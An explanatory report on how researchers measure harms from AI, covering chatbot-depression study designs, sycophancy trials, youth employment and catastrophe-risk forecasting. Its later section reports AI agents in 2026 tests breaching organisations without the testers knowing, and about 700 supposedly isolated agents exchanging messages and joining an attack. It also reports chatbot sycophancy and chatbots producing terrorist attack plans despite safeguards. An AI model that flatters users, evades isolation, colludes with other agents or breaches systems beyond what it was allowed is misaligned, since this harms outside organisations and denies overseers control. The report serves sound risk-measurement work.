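Investigators could settle many more cases if they had:

- the exact model version, its hidden instructions and its settings for each conversation
- the conversation itself, including images and anything the chatbot remembered from earlier chats
- any warnings from the company's safety systems, and what the company did about them
- a list of the companies that supplied each part of the product
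- for decisions that a person makes with AI, the person's view before and after seeing the recommendation
- health records and messages to friends or family, with consent where possible.

The first and fourth items contain little about the user, so companies could keep them for years with almost no loss of privacy. The conversations are much more sensitive. If a chatbot has a billion users and courts examine 100 deaths a year, the company would be storing the private conversations of ten million people for every death examined. Hackers could steal them, and police or a divorcing spouse's lawyer could demand them. Some users would also stop confiding in the chatbot, including a few who might have no other source of help.

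A company could delete conversations after 90 days unless the user, a bereaved family or a court asked it to keep them. This would preserve evidence of a sudden crisis but lose much of the evidence of slow harm. In the case of the man who died after seven months, the company would have deleted the first four months of conversations by the time he died, including any sign of whether he was suicidal when he started. Letting users keep their own copies, like the ones on Rottenberg's laptop, would preserve some of this evidence without requiring the company to store everything.

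## Estimating how much AI changes outcomes in a population

Even careful review of individual cases misses much of what AI does to people. Reviewers never see the suicides that a chatbot prevented, and a graduate can't report a job that an employer decided not to advertise. To estimate effects like these, researchers compare groups with different exposure to AI and try to work out how much the groups would have differed without AI.

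### Who is exposed, and to what

*The Epidemiology of Artificial Intelligence* (Parikh, McCormick and colleagues, 2026) proposes studying AI the way epidemiologists study air pollution. Pollution researchers distinguish the soot in a city's air (ambient exposure) from the amount a particular resident breathes (personal exposure). Similarly, someone who has never opened ChatGPT can have a lot of ambient exposure to AI, for example if an algorithm chooses their news or decides how long they wait in an emergency department.

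Personal and ambient exposure need different comparisons. Researchers can compare chatbot users with non-users in the same town, but if the town's only hospital uses AI to prioritise patients, they have to compare that hospital with ones that don't, or with its own results from before it did. The analogy with soot has limits, because AI can improve health, and moderate use might help even if heavy use does harm.

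Hours of use are a crude measure of a person's exposure to AI. Two teenagers may each spend an hour a day with the same chatbot, one on algebra and the other on a break-up. Parikh and colleagues would therefore record people's access to AI, which tools they use, how intensively and for what purpose they use them, and how much they depend on them.

To illustrate how exposure varies, the paper uses a 2025 survey of 1,163 American adults by NORC, a research organisation at the University of Chicago. 57% of respondents used generative AI for at least one personal purpose. Among people without a high school diploma, 73% rarely or never used AI, compared with 41% of those with a bachelor's degree. Black adults were the most likely to use AI for health (30%, against 16% of White and 9% of Hispanic adults), though these subgroups were small. Black Americans may therefore be the most affected by AI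 health advice, whether it turns out to be harmful or beneficial.

The survey can't show which, because it measured only exposure. According to Parikh and colleagues, no nationally representative survey links AI use to health outcomes. Company data can't substitute for such a survey because they cover only users. Relying on them would be like studying the effects of smoking with data only on people who buy cigarettes.

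AI can also play four different roles in a study:

- Exposure: AI is the suspected cause, as when researchers ask whether a companion chatbot makes teenagers depressed.
- Confounder: AI affects both the suspected cause and the outcome. An algorithm may keep a teenager on social media for longer and also show her more upsetting posts, so a study that ignores the algorithm may wrongly blame the hours.
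- Mediator: AI passes on the effect of something else. Richer people may buy better AI tools, get better health information and end up healthier.
- Effect modifier: AI makes another cause stronger or weaker. Good diagnostic software might reduce the difference between new and experienced doctors.

There is little direct evidence yet that AI acts as a mediator or an effect modifier. But researchers still have to decide which role they think it plays, because they should adjust for a confounder and usually not for a mediator. For example, if income affects health partly through access to better AI tools, comparing only people with equally good tools removes part of income's effect.

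Standard methods also assume that one person's exposure doesn't affect anyone else's outcome. Suppose ten pupils in a class of 30 start spending lunch with a chatbot. The other 20 then have fewer people to talk to. If they get lonelier too, comparing users with non-users will understate the harm. Parikh and colleagues add that one person's use can change what an algorithm shows to that person's friends.

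Chatbots adapt to each user and companies keep updating them, which violates another standard assumption, that everyone gets the same treatment. A year-long study might average the effects of a harmful version from spring and a harmless one from autumn.

### A study of chatbots and teenage depression

Parikh and colleagues outline a study of whether sustained chatbot use causes depression. The researchers would recruit 13- to 17-year-olds who had never been diagnosed with depression and follow them for 12 months. Participants would report their chatbot use, and their phones would also log it, since people misjudge their own digital habits. A new case would be either a clinical diagnosis or a score of at least 11 on the PHQ-A, a depression questionnaire for adolescents. The researchers would also record mental health at the start, family circumstances, social media use and friendships, all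 of which could affect both chatbot use and depression.

The biggest difficulty is that depression might lead to chatbot use rather than result from it. Parikh and colleagues list this under "selection bias", but "reverse causation" is more specific. For example, a girl might start sleeping badly and avoiding her friends in February, download a companion app in March and score 12 on the questionnaire in May. The records would show chatbot use followed by depression, although the depression may have started first. Excluding teenagers with an earlier diagnosis wouldn't help, because nobody had diagnosed her.

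With monthly questionnaires, researchers could compare teenagers who downloaded the app with others who had the same symptoms in February but didn't download it. They could also leave out any depression that appears within, say, three months after a rise in use. This would remove many cases that began before the chats, but also any teenager whom a chatbot harmed quickly.

Estimating the harm from chatbot use is harder if loneliness and chatbot use increase each other. If a boy's chats in spring make him lonelier by June, and his loneliness leads him to chat more in July, then adjusting for his June loneliness hides some of the harm from the spring chats. If researchers don't adjust for it, they may blame the July chats for the effects of loneliness.

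Parikh and colleagues recommend methods designed for this, including marginal structural models, which give some people more weight than others. Suppose that, of 100 lonely teenagers, 80 become heavy users and 20 don't. Each heavy user gets a weight of 1/0.8, or 1.25, and each of the others gets 1/0.2, or 5, so each group counts as 100 people. The researchers do the same for teenagers who aren't lonely, and repeat it every month. In the weighted data, loneliness no longer predicts who uses the chatbot heavily. But this corrects only for things the researchers measured. If parents' divorces cause both the heavy use and the depression, and nobody asked about divorce, the estimate will still be wrong.

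The study would also have to be large. If 5% of light users and 6% of heavy users became depressed within the year, researchers would need about 8,000 teenagers in each group for an 80% chance of detecting the difference.

### Trials, cohorts and natural experiments

The depression study is a cohort study, which follows people who make their own choices. Trials and natural experiments avoid some of its problems but have others.

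| Design | What it compares | Main strength | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Randomised trial | Groups that researchers assign by chance to different chatbots, or to none | The groups are alike at the start, apart from chance differences | Usually too short for slow harms and too small for rare ones |
| Cohort study | People who choose different amounts of use | Can follow ordinary use for years | Users may differ from non-users in ways nobody measured |
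| Natural experiment | People affected by an outage, a ban or an update, and similar people who weren't | Users didn't choose the change | Something else may have changed at the same time |

*How AI and Human Behaviors Shape Psychosocial Effects of Chatbot Use* (Fang et al., 2025) reports a four-week trial of 981 adults by OpenAI and the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT). The researchers randomly assigned each person to a text chatbot or one of two voice chatbots, and to personal, impersonal or open-ended conversations. The voice chatbots at first seemed better than text at reducing loneliness, but this advantage shrank at high levels of use. Personal conversations left people slightly lonelier than open-ended ones.

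The trial is better known for its finding that people who used the chatbot more each day were lonelier, more dependent on it and less sociable. But Fang and colleagues didn't randomly assign how long people used it, so this part of the trial is in effect a small cohort study, and lonely people may have chatted more. The trial also had no group without a chatbot, so it can't show whether using one makes people lonelier.

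Researchers could test that by paying a random half of a chatbot's users to give it up for a month, as others have done with social media. But some participants would cheat, and the results might not apply to people who wouldn't give up their chatbot for any payment. It would also be unethical to give suicidal people a chatbot that researchers believed to be dangerous, so trials will never directly measure some of the worst harms.

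Natural experiments can sometimes provide evidence where a trial can't. In late 2025, for example, Character.AI stopped users under 18 from having open-ended chats with its characters. Suppose the share of its 17-year-old users who were severely lonely fell from 30% to 24% over the next few months, while the share among 18-year-olds, who kept their access, fell from 30% to 28%. The drop was four percentage points larger among the 17-year-olds, so the ban would seem to have reduced severe loneliness by that much. If half of the 17-year-olds moved to another chatbot and were no better off, the reduction among those who stopped such chats altogether would be eight points.

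This reasoning holds only if both ages would have followed the same trend without the ban. For instance, the comparison would be misleading if the 17-year-olds were also starting their last year of school.

Outages are less useful for studying slow harms. Researchers may learn from a six-hour outage who gets upset without a chatbot, but not how two years of use affected them. Updates can last longer, but companies often release them to everyone at once, which leaves no comparison group. Each update could serve as a randomized trial if companies released it to a random tenth of users a month early and let outside researchers survey both groups.

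### Compared to what?

Even a well-designed trial can test a different question from the one in the headlines. Much of the worry about chatbots concerns sycophancy, the tendency to flatter users and agree with them. A prominent 2026 study in *Science* concluded that AI sycophancy is "both prevalent and harmful". Participants discussed a real conflict in their lives with a chatbot, which was sycophantic for half of them and not for the other half. On average, those who talked to the sycophantic version were more convinced that they had been right and less inclined to apologise.

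In *Are AI Chatbots Harmful or Beneficial?*, Tappin accepts that the study was well designed but asks what the users would have done without the chatbot. Many people would probably have told a friend or a spouse, who might have taken their side even more than the chatbot did. In one experiment, the researchers told the comparison chatbot to regard the user's actions as "unreasonable, unjustified, and morally unacceptable", which few friends would do. The study found that chatbots endorsed users' actions 49% more often than humans did, but those humans were advice columnists and strangers on Reddit.

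So the experiments support the claim that a more sycophantic chatbot leaves people surer of themselves than a less sycophantic one. This helps a company choose between two versions, although no company would release one that condemns everybody. The experiments don't show that chatbots have made people less willing to apologise than they would be if chatbots didn't exist. They also measured what people said straight after one conversation, so they don't show whether anyone lost a friend. And feeling surer isn't a harm if the user was in the right.

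Tappin finds the same problem in studies that make chatbots look good. A 2025 trial tested Therabot, a chatbot experts adapted for mental health treatment, on people with clinical-level symptoms of depression, anxiety or an eating disorder. After four weeks, their symptoms had improved significantly more than those of people on a waiting list. But being on a waiting list may make people feel worse. The trial also didn't compare Therabot with a human therapist, although some of the publicity suggested that it worked as well as one.

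In another experiment, people who spent 15 minutes talking to GPT-3, an early OpenAI model, became less lonely. So did people who talked to an anonymous stranger online, but not people who watched YouTube or sat with their thoughts. No group spent the time with friends or family, which might have worked better than any of these.

The overall effect therefore depends on what chatbots replace. Suppose an evening with a chatbot lowers loneliness by three points on some scale compared with watching videos, makes no difference compared with talking to strangers, and raises it by five points compared with seeing friends. If 50% of chatbot evenings replace videos, 30% replace talking to strangers and 20% replace seeing friends, loneliness falls by half a point on average. If the shares are instead 30%, 30% and 40%, the same chatbot raises average loneliness by 1.1 points.

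Researchers could find out what chatbot use replaces by using time diaries, or by having people stop using chatbots and seeing what they do instead. Tappin warns that finding this out will get harder as more people use AI, because the friend someone would have called may also be busy talking to a chatbot.

The European Union's AI Act has a similar gap. It bans manipulative AI that causes people to make a significantly harmful decision "that they would not have otherwise taken". Tappin can't find an explanation of "otherwise" in the Act or its guidelines. It could mean without AI, with a different version of the same AI, or with an ordinary advertisement, and whether a company broke the law could depend on which meaning is used.

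### From a relative risk to a share of all cases

Once researchers have a good estimate of the relative risk (RR), they can calculate the population attributable fraction, which is the share of all cases in a population that wouldn't have happened without the exposure. If p is the share of people who are exposed:

population attributable fraction = p(RR − 1) / (1 + p(RR − 1))

This invented example uses 100,000 teenagers, 30% of whom use a chatbot:

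| | Teenagers | Became depressed in a year | Rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chatbot users | 30,000 | 1,980 | 6.6% |
| Non-users | 70,000 | 3,850 | 5.5% |

RR is 6.6 divided by 5.5, or 1.2. The formula gives 0.06 divided by 1.06, or about 5.7%. That is 330 of the 5,830 cases, which is how many more cases users had than they would have had at the non-users' rate.

The fraction is correct only if users would have had the same rate as non-users without the chatbot. Suppose the researchers also asked who was lonely before the year began:

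| | Users | Depressed users | Non-users | Depressed non-users |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lonely | 9,600 | 960 (10%) | 7,000 | 700 (10%) |
| Not lonely | 20,400 | 1,020 (5%) | 63,000 | 3,150 (5%) |

The totals are the same as before, but among equally lonely teenagers, users were no more likely to become depressed than non-users. Users had a higher overall rate only because more of them were lonely to begin with. If nothing else differed between the groups, the chatbot caused none of the 330 cases.

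The same totals could also result from a much bigger effect. Suppose loneliness wasn't a confounder, and 5% of all the teenagers would have become depressed if chatbots didn't exist, but the rate among non-users is 5.5% because their friends now spend less time with them. Chatbots are then responsible for 830 of the 5,830 cases, or 14%. The first table is therefore compatible with an attributable fraction of zero, 5.7% or 14%, and no calculation from that table alone can show which is right.

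Confounding usually explains only part of the difference. If adjusting for loneliness lowered the RR from 1.2 to 1.1, the formula would give 2.9%. For an adjusted RR, epidemiologists prefer to multiply the share of cases who were exposed by (RR − 1)/RR, which gives 3.1% here. Chance would add more uncertainty in a real study. If 30% of people were exposed and the RR could be anywhere from 0.95 to 1.5, chatbots could be preventing a few cases or causing as many as 13% of them.

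The value of p also has to cover the same kind of AI use as the study that produced RR. If an RR of 1.2 applies only to heavy users, and they make up 5% of the population, the fraction is about 1%. Using NORC's 57% instead, which includes people who only use AI to plan holidays, would give 10%.

### Employment as a test case

Economists have better data on jobs than epidemiologists have on chatbots and depression, but they still disagree about whether AI is hurting young workers.

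Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen (2026), in *Canaries in the Coal Mine?*, used records from ADP, an American payroll company, on between 3.5 and 5 million workers a month. They ranked occupations by how many of their tasks a language model could speed up, and compared the most exposed two fifths with the rest. Among workers aged 22 to 25, employment in the more exposed occupations fell by about 11% between November 2022, when ChatGPT came out, and June 2026, while in the less exposed ones it grew by about 10%. Employment in the more exposed occupations therefore ended about 19% lower than if it had grown as fast as in the others. Experienced workers had no comparable gap.

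The 19% gap came from employers hiring fewer young people, not from more of them leaving, so it doesn't mean that 19% of these young workers lost their jobs. The gap may also overstate the share of exposed jobs that AI removed, because people who aren't hired for those jobs may take jobs in the comparison group. For example, suppose each group would have employed 100 people without AI. If AI stops employers from filling ten of the exposed jobs, and the ten people who would have had them take less exposed jobs instead, employment is 90 in the exposed group and 110 in the other. The gap is 18%, although AI removed only 10% of the exposed jobs and everybody still has work. As in the classroom example, one group's exposure changes the other group's outcome.

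*The Early Impacts of AI on Employment among Recent College Graduates* (Fairlie and Wu, 2026) used the US government's monthly household survey to compare recent graduates' unemployment in June, July and August 2026 with that of earlier summers, older graduates and young people who hadn't been to college. It found no spike and no significant rise relative to either group. Including people who said they wanted a job but weren't officially unemployed added nearly two percentage points to the graduates' rate but didn't change this conclusion.

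*The Broken Ladder* (Lambert and Schindler, 2026) suggests that other researchers may have blamed AI for the effects of remote work. Managers find it harder to train and supervise beginners who work from home, so they may prefer experienced staff. The same occupations tend to be exposed to both AI and remote work. Software developers rank near the top for both and electricians near the bottom, and the correlation between the two rankings is 0.77.

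The paper used data on 243 million new hires in the United States, Britain, Canada and Australia to estimate how much the junior share of hires fell in occupations more exposed to AI. The table shows the fall in percentage points for each standard deviation increase in exposure. A standard deviation measures how much exposure typically varies between occupations.

| | Estimated alone | Estimated together |
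|---|---|---|
| AI exposure | 1.34 | 0.41 |
| Remote-work exposure | 1.69 | 1.42 |

When the calculation includes both AI use and remote work, most of the apparent AI effect disappears, while most of the remote-work effect remains. We would expect this if remote work is a confounder.

### How far the job studies conflict

The 19% gap and Fairlie and Wu's result are compatible. About 57% of the young workers in the payroll data were in the more exposed occupations, so the 11% fall there would have cut total employment of 22- to 25-year-olds by about 6% on its own. Growth in other occupations made up for most of that, and the total fell by only 1.9%. If a graduate who would have been a programmer now works in a shop, the payroll data include one fewer programmer, but she isn't unemployed. She may still be worse off, which the unemployment rate doesn't measure.

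Fairlie and Wu's result doesn't prove that AI had no effect either, because a survey can miss small changes in a small group. If AI also hurt young people without degrees, comparing them with graduates would hide part of the effect. Brynjolfsson and colleagues did find a similar gap in occupations with few graduates.

Brynjolfsson and colleagues disagree with Lambert and Schindler about the role of remote work. When Brynjolfsson and colleagues adjusted for it, the difference between the most and least exposed fifths of occupations shrank only from about 18 points to 15. They also followed Lambert and Schindler's method as closely as they could and still found that AI exposure predicted a fall in young people's share of hires. The disagreement may come partly from the data. Lambert and Schindler used online CVs, which cover many more people than payrolls but may be less reliable, and they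 classified workers as junior by position and work history rather than age.

Timing counts against AI as the original cause. In his forklightning newsletter post *Remote work containerized the office, paving the way for AI*, the economist David Deming points out that junior workers' share of hires was already about five points below its 2019 level on the day ChatGPT came out. The New York Fed attributes 64% of the post-pandemic rise in young graduates' unemployment to remote work, according to The Daily Upside's *Don't Blame AI for Youth Unemployment as Low-Hire, Low-Fire Job Market Continues*. But AI could still be a reason the decline continued. In the payroll data, the most exposed occupations boomed early in the pandemic and were back to roughly their earlier relative position by November 2022. They then fell about 17 points below it and were still falling in 2026, a year after Lambert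 and Schindler's data end.

Jobs that are exposed to AI but hard to do from home, such as bank teller and receptionist, help separate the effect of AI from that of remote work. Even among jobs that people can't do remotely, young workers' employment grew more slowly in those with more AI exposure. Remote work alone is unlikely to explain that.

One of the payroll study's two bigger weaknesses is that adjusting for the share of graduates in each occupation halves the gap between the most and least exposed fifths, from about 18 points to 9. If something other than AI hurt graduates, such as disrupted schooling during the pandemic, the smaller figure is more accurate. But AI may replace the kind of knowledge people learn at university, in which case the adjustment removes part of AI's real effect.

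ADP's clients also aren't typical of the country. From 2022 to 2024, the gap between the most and least exposed fifths was about 13 points in the payroll data. In a large government survey, it was only 2 points, too small to distinguish from zero. The two sources match closely for professional, information and financial services. They differ most for education, health and public administration, and changes in how the government weighted its survey may explain some of the difference.

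Brynjolfsson and colleagues say that their figures are descriptive and don't measure what AI caused. Remote work and other changes probably started the decline in junior hiring, and AI has probably added to it in some office jobs by an amount nobody can yet estimate well. A harm count therefore shouldn't include the 19% as jobs lost to AI.

Brynjolfsson and colleagues' ideal data set would record the age and occupation of every worker in the country and be updated frequently. It would show whether the gap exists outside ADP's clients, but to find the cause, researchers would also need to know which employers use AI. The exposure rankings only estimate what AI could do in each occupation. Lambert and Schindler could tell from job adverts which employers offered remote work, and they found that those employers later hired fewer juniors, but they had no equivalent measure for AI.

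With records of which employers adopted AI and which adopted remote work, researchers could compare junior hiring at employers that adopted one, both or neither. This comparison could also mislead, because employers that already planned to hire fewer beginners might be more likely to buy AI. A company that introduced AI in a random half of its branches would provide much stronger evidence. Researchers could also study companies that order staff back to the office. If remote work is the main cause of the decline in junior hiring, hiring should recover at those companies even if they keep using AI.

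## Tracking catastrophes that have not happened

Economists disagree about AI's effect on jobs, but they have millions of hires to study. Researchers tracking AI catastrophes have none to count until one happens, when it is too late to prevent it. If that disaster reached every country, there would also be no unexposed group for comparison.

### What quiet years can show

ChatGPT came out about four years ago, and as far as anyone knows, AI hasn't caused a catastrophe since. If the probability of a catastrophe is p in every year, the chance of n quiet years in a row is (1 − p)ⁿ. Statisticians who work at 95% confidence reject any value of p that would have made such a quiet run less than 5% likely. The highest value they can't reject is:

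p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n)

Four years without a catastrophe put the 95% upper limit on its yearly probability at about 53%. If the probability were that high, the world would still get through four years without one about one time in 20. Thirty years without a catastrophe would lower the limit to 9.5%, and a hundred would lower it to 3%. Showing that the probability is below 1 in 1,000 a year would take about 3,000 years without a catastrophe.

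The formula also assumes that conditions stay constant for all 3,000 years, but they haven't stayed constant for even four. The absence of a catastrophe in 2023 is evidence about the AI systems of 2023, and each year provides only one such observation. Airlines largely avoid this problem because they make tens of millions of flights a year, so they can learn about today's aircraft from today's flights.

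The 53% is an upper limit, not an estimate, and years without a catastrophe are evidence against very high risks. Suppose someone considers annual risks of 20% and 1% equally likely. After four years without a catastrophe, they should give the 20% figure a probability of only 30%. But someone evenly split between 1% and 0.1% would barely move, giving the 1% figure a probability of 49%. Even a 20% chance of catastrophe by 2100 is only about 0.3% a year, so four quiet years are almost no evidence for or against it.

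Smaller disasters could provide more data. *The problem with P(doom)* (Harford, 2026) describes the Automatic AI Risks Outlook, a project in which AI programs forecast AI disasters ranging from the loss of a billion pounds or a thousand lives to the death of 10% of the world's population. People can observe the smaller losses and may learn something from them about the larger ones.

How much researchers can learn about catastrophes from smaller accidents depends on how quickly accidents become rarer as they get deadlier. Suppose AI accidents that kill at least ten people happen ten times a year. If each tenfold increase in deaths makes accidents ten times rarer, one that kills at least a million people should happen about once in 10,000 years. If it makes accidents only five times rarer, one that deadly should happen about once in 300 years. An engineered epidemic might follow neither pattern,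 because it has little in common with the accidents in the data.

People therefore also use substitutes for outcomes, each of which needs an assumption that its own data can't check:

| Substitute | What someone can observe | What they still have to assume |
|---|---|---|
| Capability tests | Whether a model can do a dangerous task | How often people would use it that way and succeed |
| Failures of safeguards | How often a model gives help it should refuse | How much the help improves an attack |
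| Near misses | How often events come close to disaster | How often the last barrier would fail |
| Scenario models | Evidence about some of the steps | The other steps, and how the steps depend on each other |
| Expert forecasts | What experts believe | That skill at ordinary forecasts carries over |

### Capability thresholds

Many large developers set capability thresholds, which means they decide in advance that a model needs stronger safeguards if it can do some dangerous task, such as helping a novice make a biological weapon. Crossing a threshold works as a leading indicator if the ability appears before the harm. But *Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling* (Jackson, Raman and colleagues, 2026) points out that a capability is a source of risk, not a risk in itself, because harm also depends on the attackers and on how well their targets can defend themselves. Two models with the same test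 score could carry very different risks if only 50 vetted laboratories can use one and anybody can download the other.

Anthropic's first Responsible Scaling Policy sorted models into AI Safety Levels, loosely based on the biosafety levels for laboratories. Level 2 covered the general-purpose models of the time. Level 3 was for models that posed a substantial risk of helping with weapons of mass destruction or had some ability to replicate on their own.

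*Measurement Challenges in AI Catastrophic Risk Governance and Safety Frameworks* (Kasirzadeh, 2024) treated the levels as an instrument for measuring something nobody can observe, and questioned the instrument's validity and reliability.

Anthropic's policy defined a catastrophe as, for example, thousands of deaths or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage "directly caused by an AI model", but didn't rigorously justify those numbers. Several models could each stay below the threshold but together exceed it, and a war that followed an AI arms race might not count. The ratings also depended on the red team's skill, so a more inventive team might have put the same model a level higher. Anthropic hadn't yet worked out the details of level 4, and there was no good way to hold a developer responsible for rating a model too low. These are arguments about what could go wrong, and Kasirzadeh didn't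 test how often two teams would rate the same model differently.

Anthropic has since rewritten the policy. According to the company's page *Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy* (April 2026), version 3.0 took effect in February 2026 and relies on Frontier Safety Roadmaps and Risk Reports. Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* (February 2026) reports that Anthropic dropped its pledge to pause development if it lacked adequate safeguards.

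Anthropic still uses capability thresholds. Its *System Card: Claude Fable 5 & Claude Mythos 5* (June 2026) concluded that Mythos 5 without safeguards could "significantly uplift well-resourced threat actors" but hadn't crossed the threshold for novel chemical or biological weapons. The uplift may be a more useful early warning than the uncrossed threshold.

### When safeguards fail

In November 2026, the US Government Accountability Office reported that ChatGPT, Claude, Gemini and Grok had all produced viable plans for terrorist attacks when its investigators prompted them, according to Homeland Security Newswire's *Terrorists Aren't Waiting for AI Safety to Catch Up*. This is a bad result, but it doesn't show how often each chatbot fails. A chatbot that complies once in 3,000 attempts could be counted as a failure just like one that complies once in three.

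It is also hard to tell how much such help improves an attack. The same article draws on interviews with 27 former members of Boko Haram, a Nigerian jihadist group, who described using AI to study failed attacks and improve their security. The interviews are evidence that one group found AI useful, but they can't show how many more people the group killed as a result. *Will generative AI fundamentally change terrorist threats*, from the Combating Terrorism Center at West Point, finds limited evidence that generative AI significantly improves terrorists' operational capability, and argues that terrorists have historically preferred cheap, reliable tools. Homeland Security Newswire's article accepts that none of these cases has amounted to a catastrophe.

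### The 2026 breaches as near misses

Details of the Hugging Face break-in came out in stages. OpenAI disclosed in late July that its models had breached Hugging Face during a test without the researchers running it knowing, according to *Bloomberg*, Insider.gr's Greek summary of a Bloomberg article. Other developers soon disclosed similar incidents. Anthropic said its models had breached three organisations during badly configured tests dating back to April, according to Anadolu Agency's *Anthropic says Claude models breached 3 organizations during cybersecurity tests* (July 2026).

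In August, METR, an independent research group that evaluates AI models, published *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration...* (2026). It describes about 1,200 supposedly isolated agents that exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files. About 700 of the agents joined the attack.

Harvard Gazette's *Is it already too late to reduce catastrophic AI risk?* puts the year's total much higher, at "hundreds" of corporate and government systems breached by agents from OpenAI, Anthropic, Meta and Google, but gives no source for this. One organisation can have hundreds of systems, so the figure might cover only a handful of organisations. Without an agreed unit for counting breaches, nobody can say whether there were more in the autumn than in the spring.

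Breaking into a company already harms it, so the breaches are near misses only in relation to something much worse, such as people permanently losing control of AI systems. Breakthrough Journal argues that the breaches are weak evidence about products on sale, because OpenAI had deliberately disabled its standard safeguards for the test, much as manufacturers push prototype aircraft to their limits. This is a good reason not to treat the breaches as evidence about ordinary ChatGPT use. But they are also evidence about how OpenAI runs its tests, because containing the agents was OpenAI's job and Hugging Face hadn't agreed to take part.

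Jackson and colleagues write that near misses and other precursors of AI catastrophes are poorly documented. A consistent record would contain, for each event:

- the date, the model version, and whether the model was under test or in public use
- which safeguards were on, which were off, and which failed
- who noticed, and how long it took them
- the number of outside organisations affected
- the worst plausible outcome, and what prevented it
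- how confident investigators are that AI played a part
- how much testing or use the developer did over the same period.

The entry on AI's role matters because that role may remain unclear for years. One of the ten test cases in *Designing escalation criteria for international AI incident response* (2026) is a possible near miss in which nobody had confirmed that AI was involved, and the accused already knew some toxicology. The amount of testing is the denominator needed to calculate a rate.

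Even a complete record of near misses wouldn't give the probability of a catastrophe. Suppose there are 20 near misses a year, and in each one a single remaining barrier prevents a catastrophe. If that barrier fails once in 200 times, we should expect a catastrophe every ten years, but if it fails once in 20,000 times, we should expect one every thousand years. By the formula for quiet years, 20 near misses without a catastrophe show only that the barrier fails less than about 14% of the time.

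### Multiplying the steps

A scenario model divides a disaster into steps, estimates each one and multiplies the results. *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse* (Murray, Quarks and colleagues, 2025) presents nine such models of cyberattacks. Each multiplies the number of attackers, the attempts each attacker makes in a year, the chance that an attempt succeeds and the damage from a successful attempt. The team first estimated these numbers without AI and then asked how AI would change them.

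This invented chain concerns attacks on the electricity supply:

| Step | Best guess | Plausible range |
|---|---|---|
| Attempts in a year | 10 | 5 to 20 |
| AI gives useful help despite its safeguards | 50% | 40% to 60% |
| The attackers get into a power company's network | 20% | 15% to 25% |
| They black out a large region before anyone stops them | 1% | 0.01% to 10% |
| The blackout kills more than 50 people | 30% | 20% to 40% |

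Multiplying the best guesses gives 0.003 such disasters a year, or about one every 330 years. Varying the blackout step from 0.01% to 10%, with the other rows at their best guesses, moves the result from one disaster in 33,000 years to one in 33, a thousandfold difference. The ranges of the other four rows combined produce only a twentyfold difference. Even if researchers found the exact values for those four, they might still not know whether the risk was negligible or alarming.

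Averaging doesn't solve the problem. If the chance of a blackout is equally likely to be 0.01%, 1% or 10%, the average is one disaster in about 90 years, and the 10% value accounts for 91% of the expected disasters. The average depends almost entirely on whether the most pessimistic expert should get a third of the weight.

Multiplying the probabilities is also valid only if the steps are independent. If two steps each have a 10% chance of success, the chance of completing both is 1%. But if the attackers who manage one always manage the other, it is 10%. Jackson and colleagues think AI capabilities are probably correlated, since an AI model that is good at writing malicious software is probably also good at helping it avoid detection. Most current risk models assume independence anyway, partly because a model with ten parameters has 45 pairs to check.

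Nine cybersecurity experts who estimated the numbers in one of Murray and colleagues' models disagreed far more about quantities, such as the number of attackers, than about probabilities. Murray and colleagues advise against using their exact results for decisions. They published the results so that experts could see precisely where their views differ, which is hard with a phrase like "serious risk". Jackson and colleagues add that the same safeguard can be the one that would help most in two models with very different totals.

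GovAI's *Dual Use AI Capabilities and the Risk of Bioterrorism* uses a simple model to estimate risk from hypothetical test results. If AI enabled an extra 10% of science and engineering graduates to make pathogens as complex as influenza, and also helped them plan attacks, the annual probability of an epidemic caused by a lone attacker might rise from 0.15% to 1.0%. The report estimates that this increase would mean 12,000 extra expected deaths a year, which implies about 1.4 million deaths per epidemic. If a typical epidemic killed a tenth as many people, the extra expected deaths would fall to 1,200 a year, even if the test results stayed the same.

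Scenarios can be useful without probabilities. In 2026, Harvard Kennedy School's Belfer Center published a "pre-mortem" of a major AI-enabled terror event. A pre-mortem imagines that a disaster has happened and works out how. This one defines the event as a terrorist incident that causes more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage, thresholds taken from laws on advanced AI. Stephen Casper, a co-author, told Harvard Gazette that the AI involved would probably be either a poorly safeguarded commercial model or one that anyone can download and modify. He thinks there are credible risks "within months, or a year or two, if not now", but says it is hard to predict when a particular event will happen.

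### What forecasters expect

In May and June 2026, the Forecasting Research Institute asked AI experts, members of the public and "superforecasters", people with unusually good records of prediction, how likely a similar event was, defined as any AI-driven event that kills at least 50 people or does $100 billion in damage. The institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* reports that the median expert saw a 62% chance of one by the end of 2050, the median superforecaster 70% and the median member of the public 35%. Unlike this definition, Belfer's would include a terrorist attack that did $5 billion in damage without hurting anyone and exclude an accident that killed 60 people.

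The institute also asked about an AI catastrophe that kills more than 10% of the world's population. The median expert put the chance by 2050 at 1% if AI progresses slowly until 2030 and 5% if it progresses rapidly.

*Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026) reports figures that sound much more alarming, but they can't be compared directly with forecasts of mass death. The study also counted more than $100 billion in losses, or civilisation-scale damage to democracy or privacy, as a catastrophe. In this Delphi study, a panel of 272 experts gave anonymous ratings, read each other's reasoning and revised their answers. They judged 18 of 24 risks more than 10% likely to cause a catastrophe by 2030, according to IDM's *AI Risks Could Turn Catastrophic by 2030, Experts Warn*. The chance of at least one catastrophe would be over 85% if the 18 risks were independent, but could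 be barely above 10% if a single event would set off all of them.

AI forecasters are cheaper and faster than panels. Harford reports that the AI forecasters in the Automatic AI Risks Outlook put the chance of AI killing about a billion people at less than 0.5% by 2030 and less than 5% by 2050. Astral Codex Ten's *The AI Forecasting Agenda* says the best AI forecasters now match or beat top humans on ordinary questions, but that in a test about a year earlier, AI did significantly worse on questions of the form "if this happens, how likely is that?" Jackson and colleagues consider it circular to ask AI systems to estimate the danger from AI systems.

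Some forecasts can be checked soon. The Forecasting Research Institute's median expert expects the FBI to report $25 billion in cybercrime losses for 2026 if AI progress is slow and $31 billion if it is rapid. If experts answer such questions accurately, their forecasts about catastrophes would deserve somewhat more trust, though a catastrophe might happen suddenly, while cybercrime losses change gradually.

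### The dispute over p(doom)

In September 2026, Evan Hubinger, a safety researcher at Anthropic, wrote that he personally put the chance of AI killing all humans within the next decade above 10%. Harford objects that nobody can score such estimates. Forecasters learn by making precise predictions with deadlines and checking whether they come true, which doesn't work if the prediction is that everyone dies.

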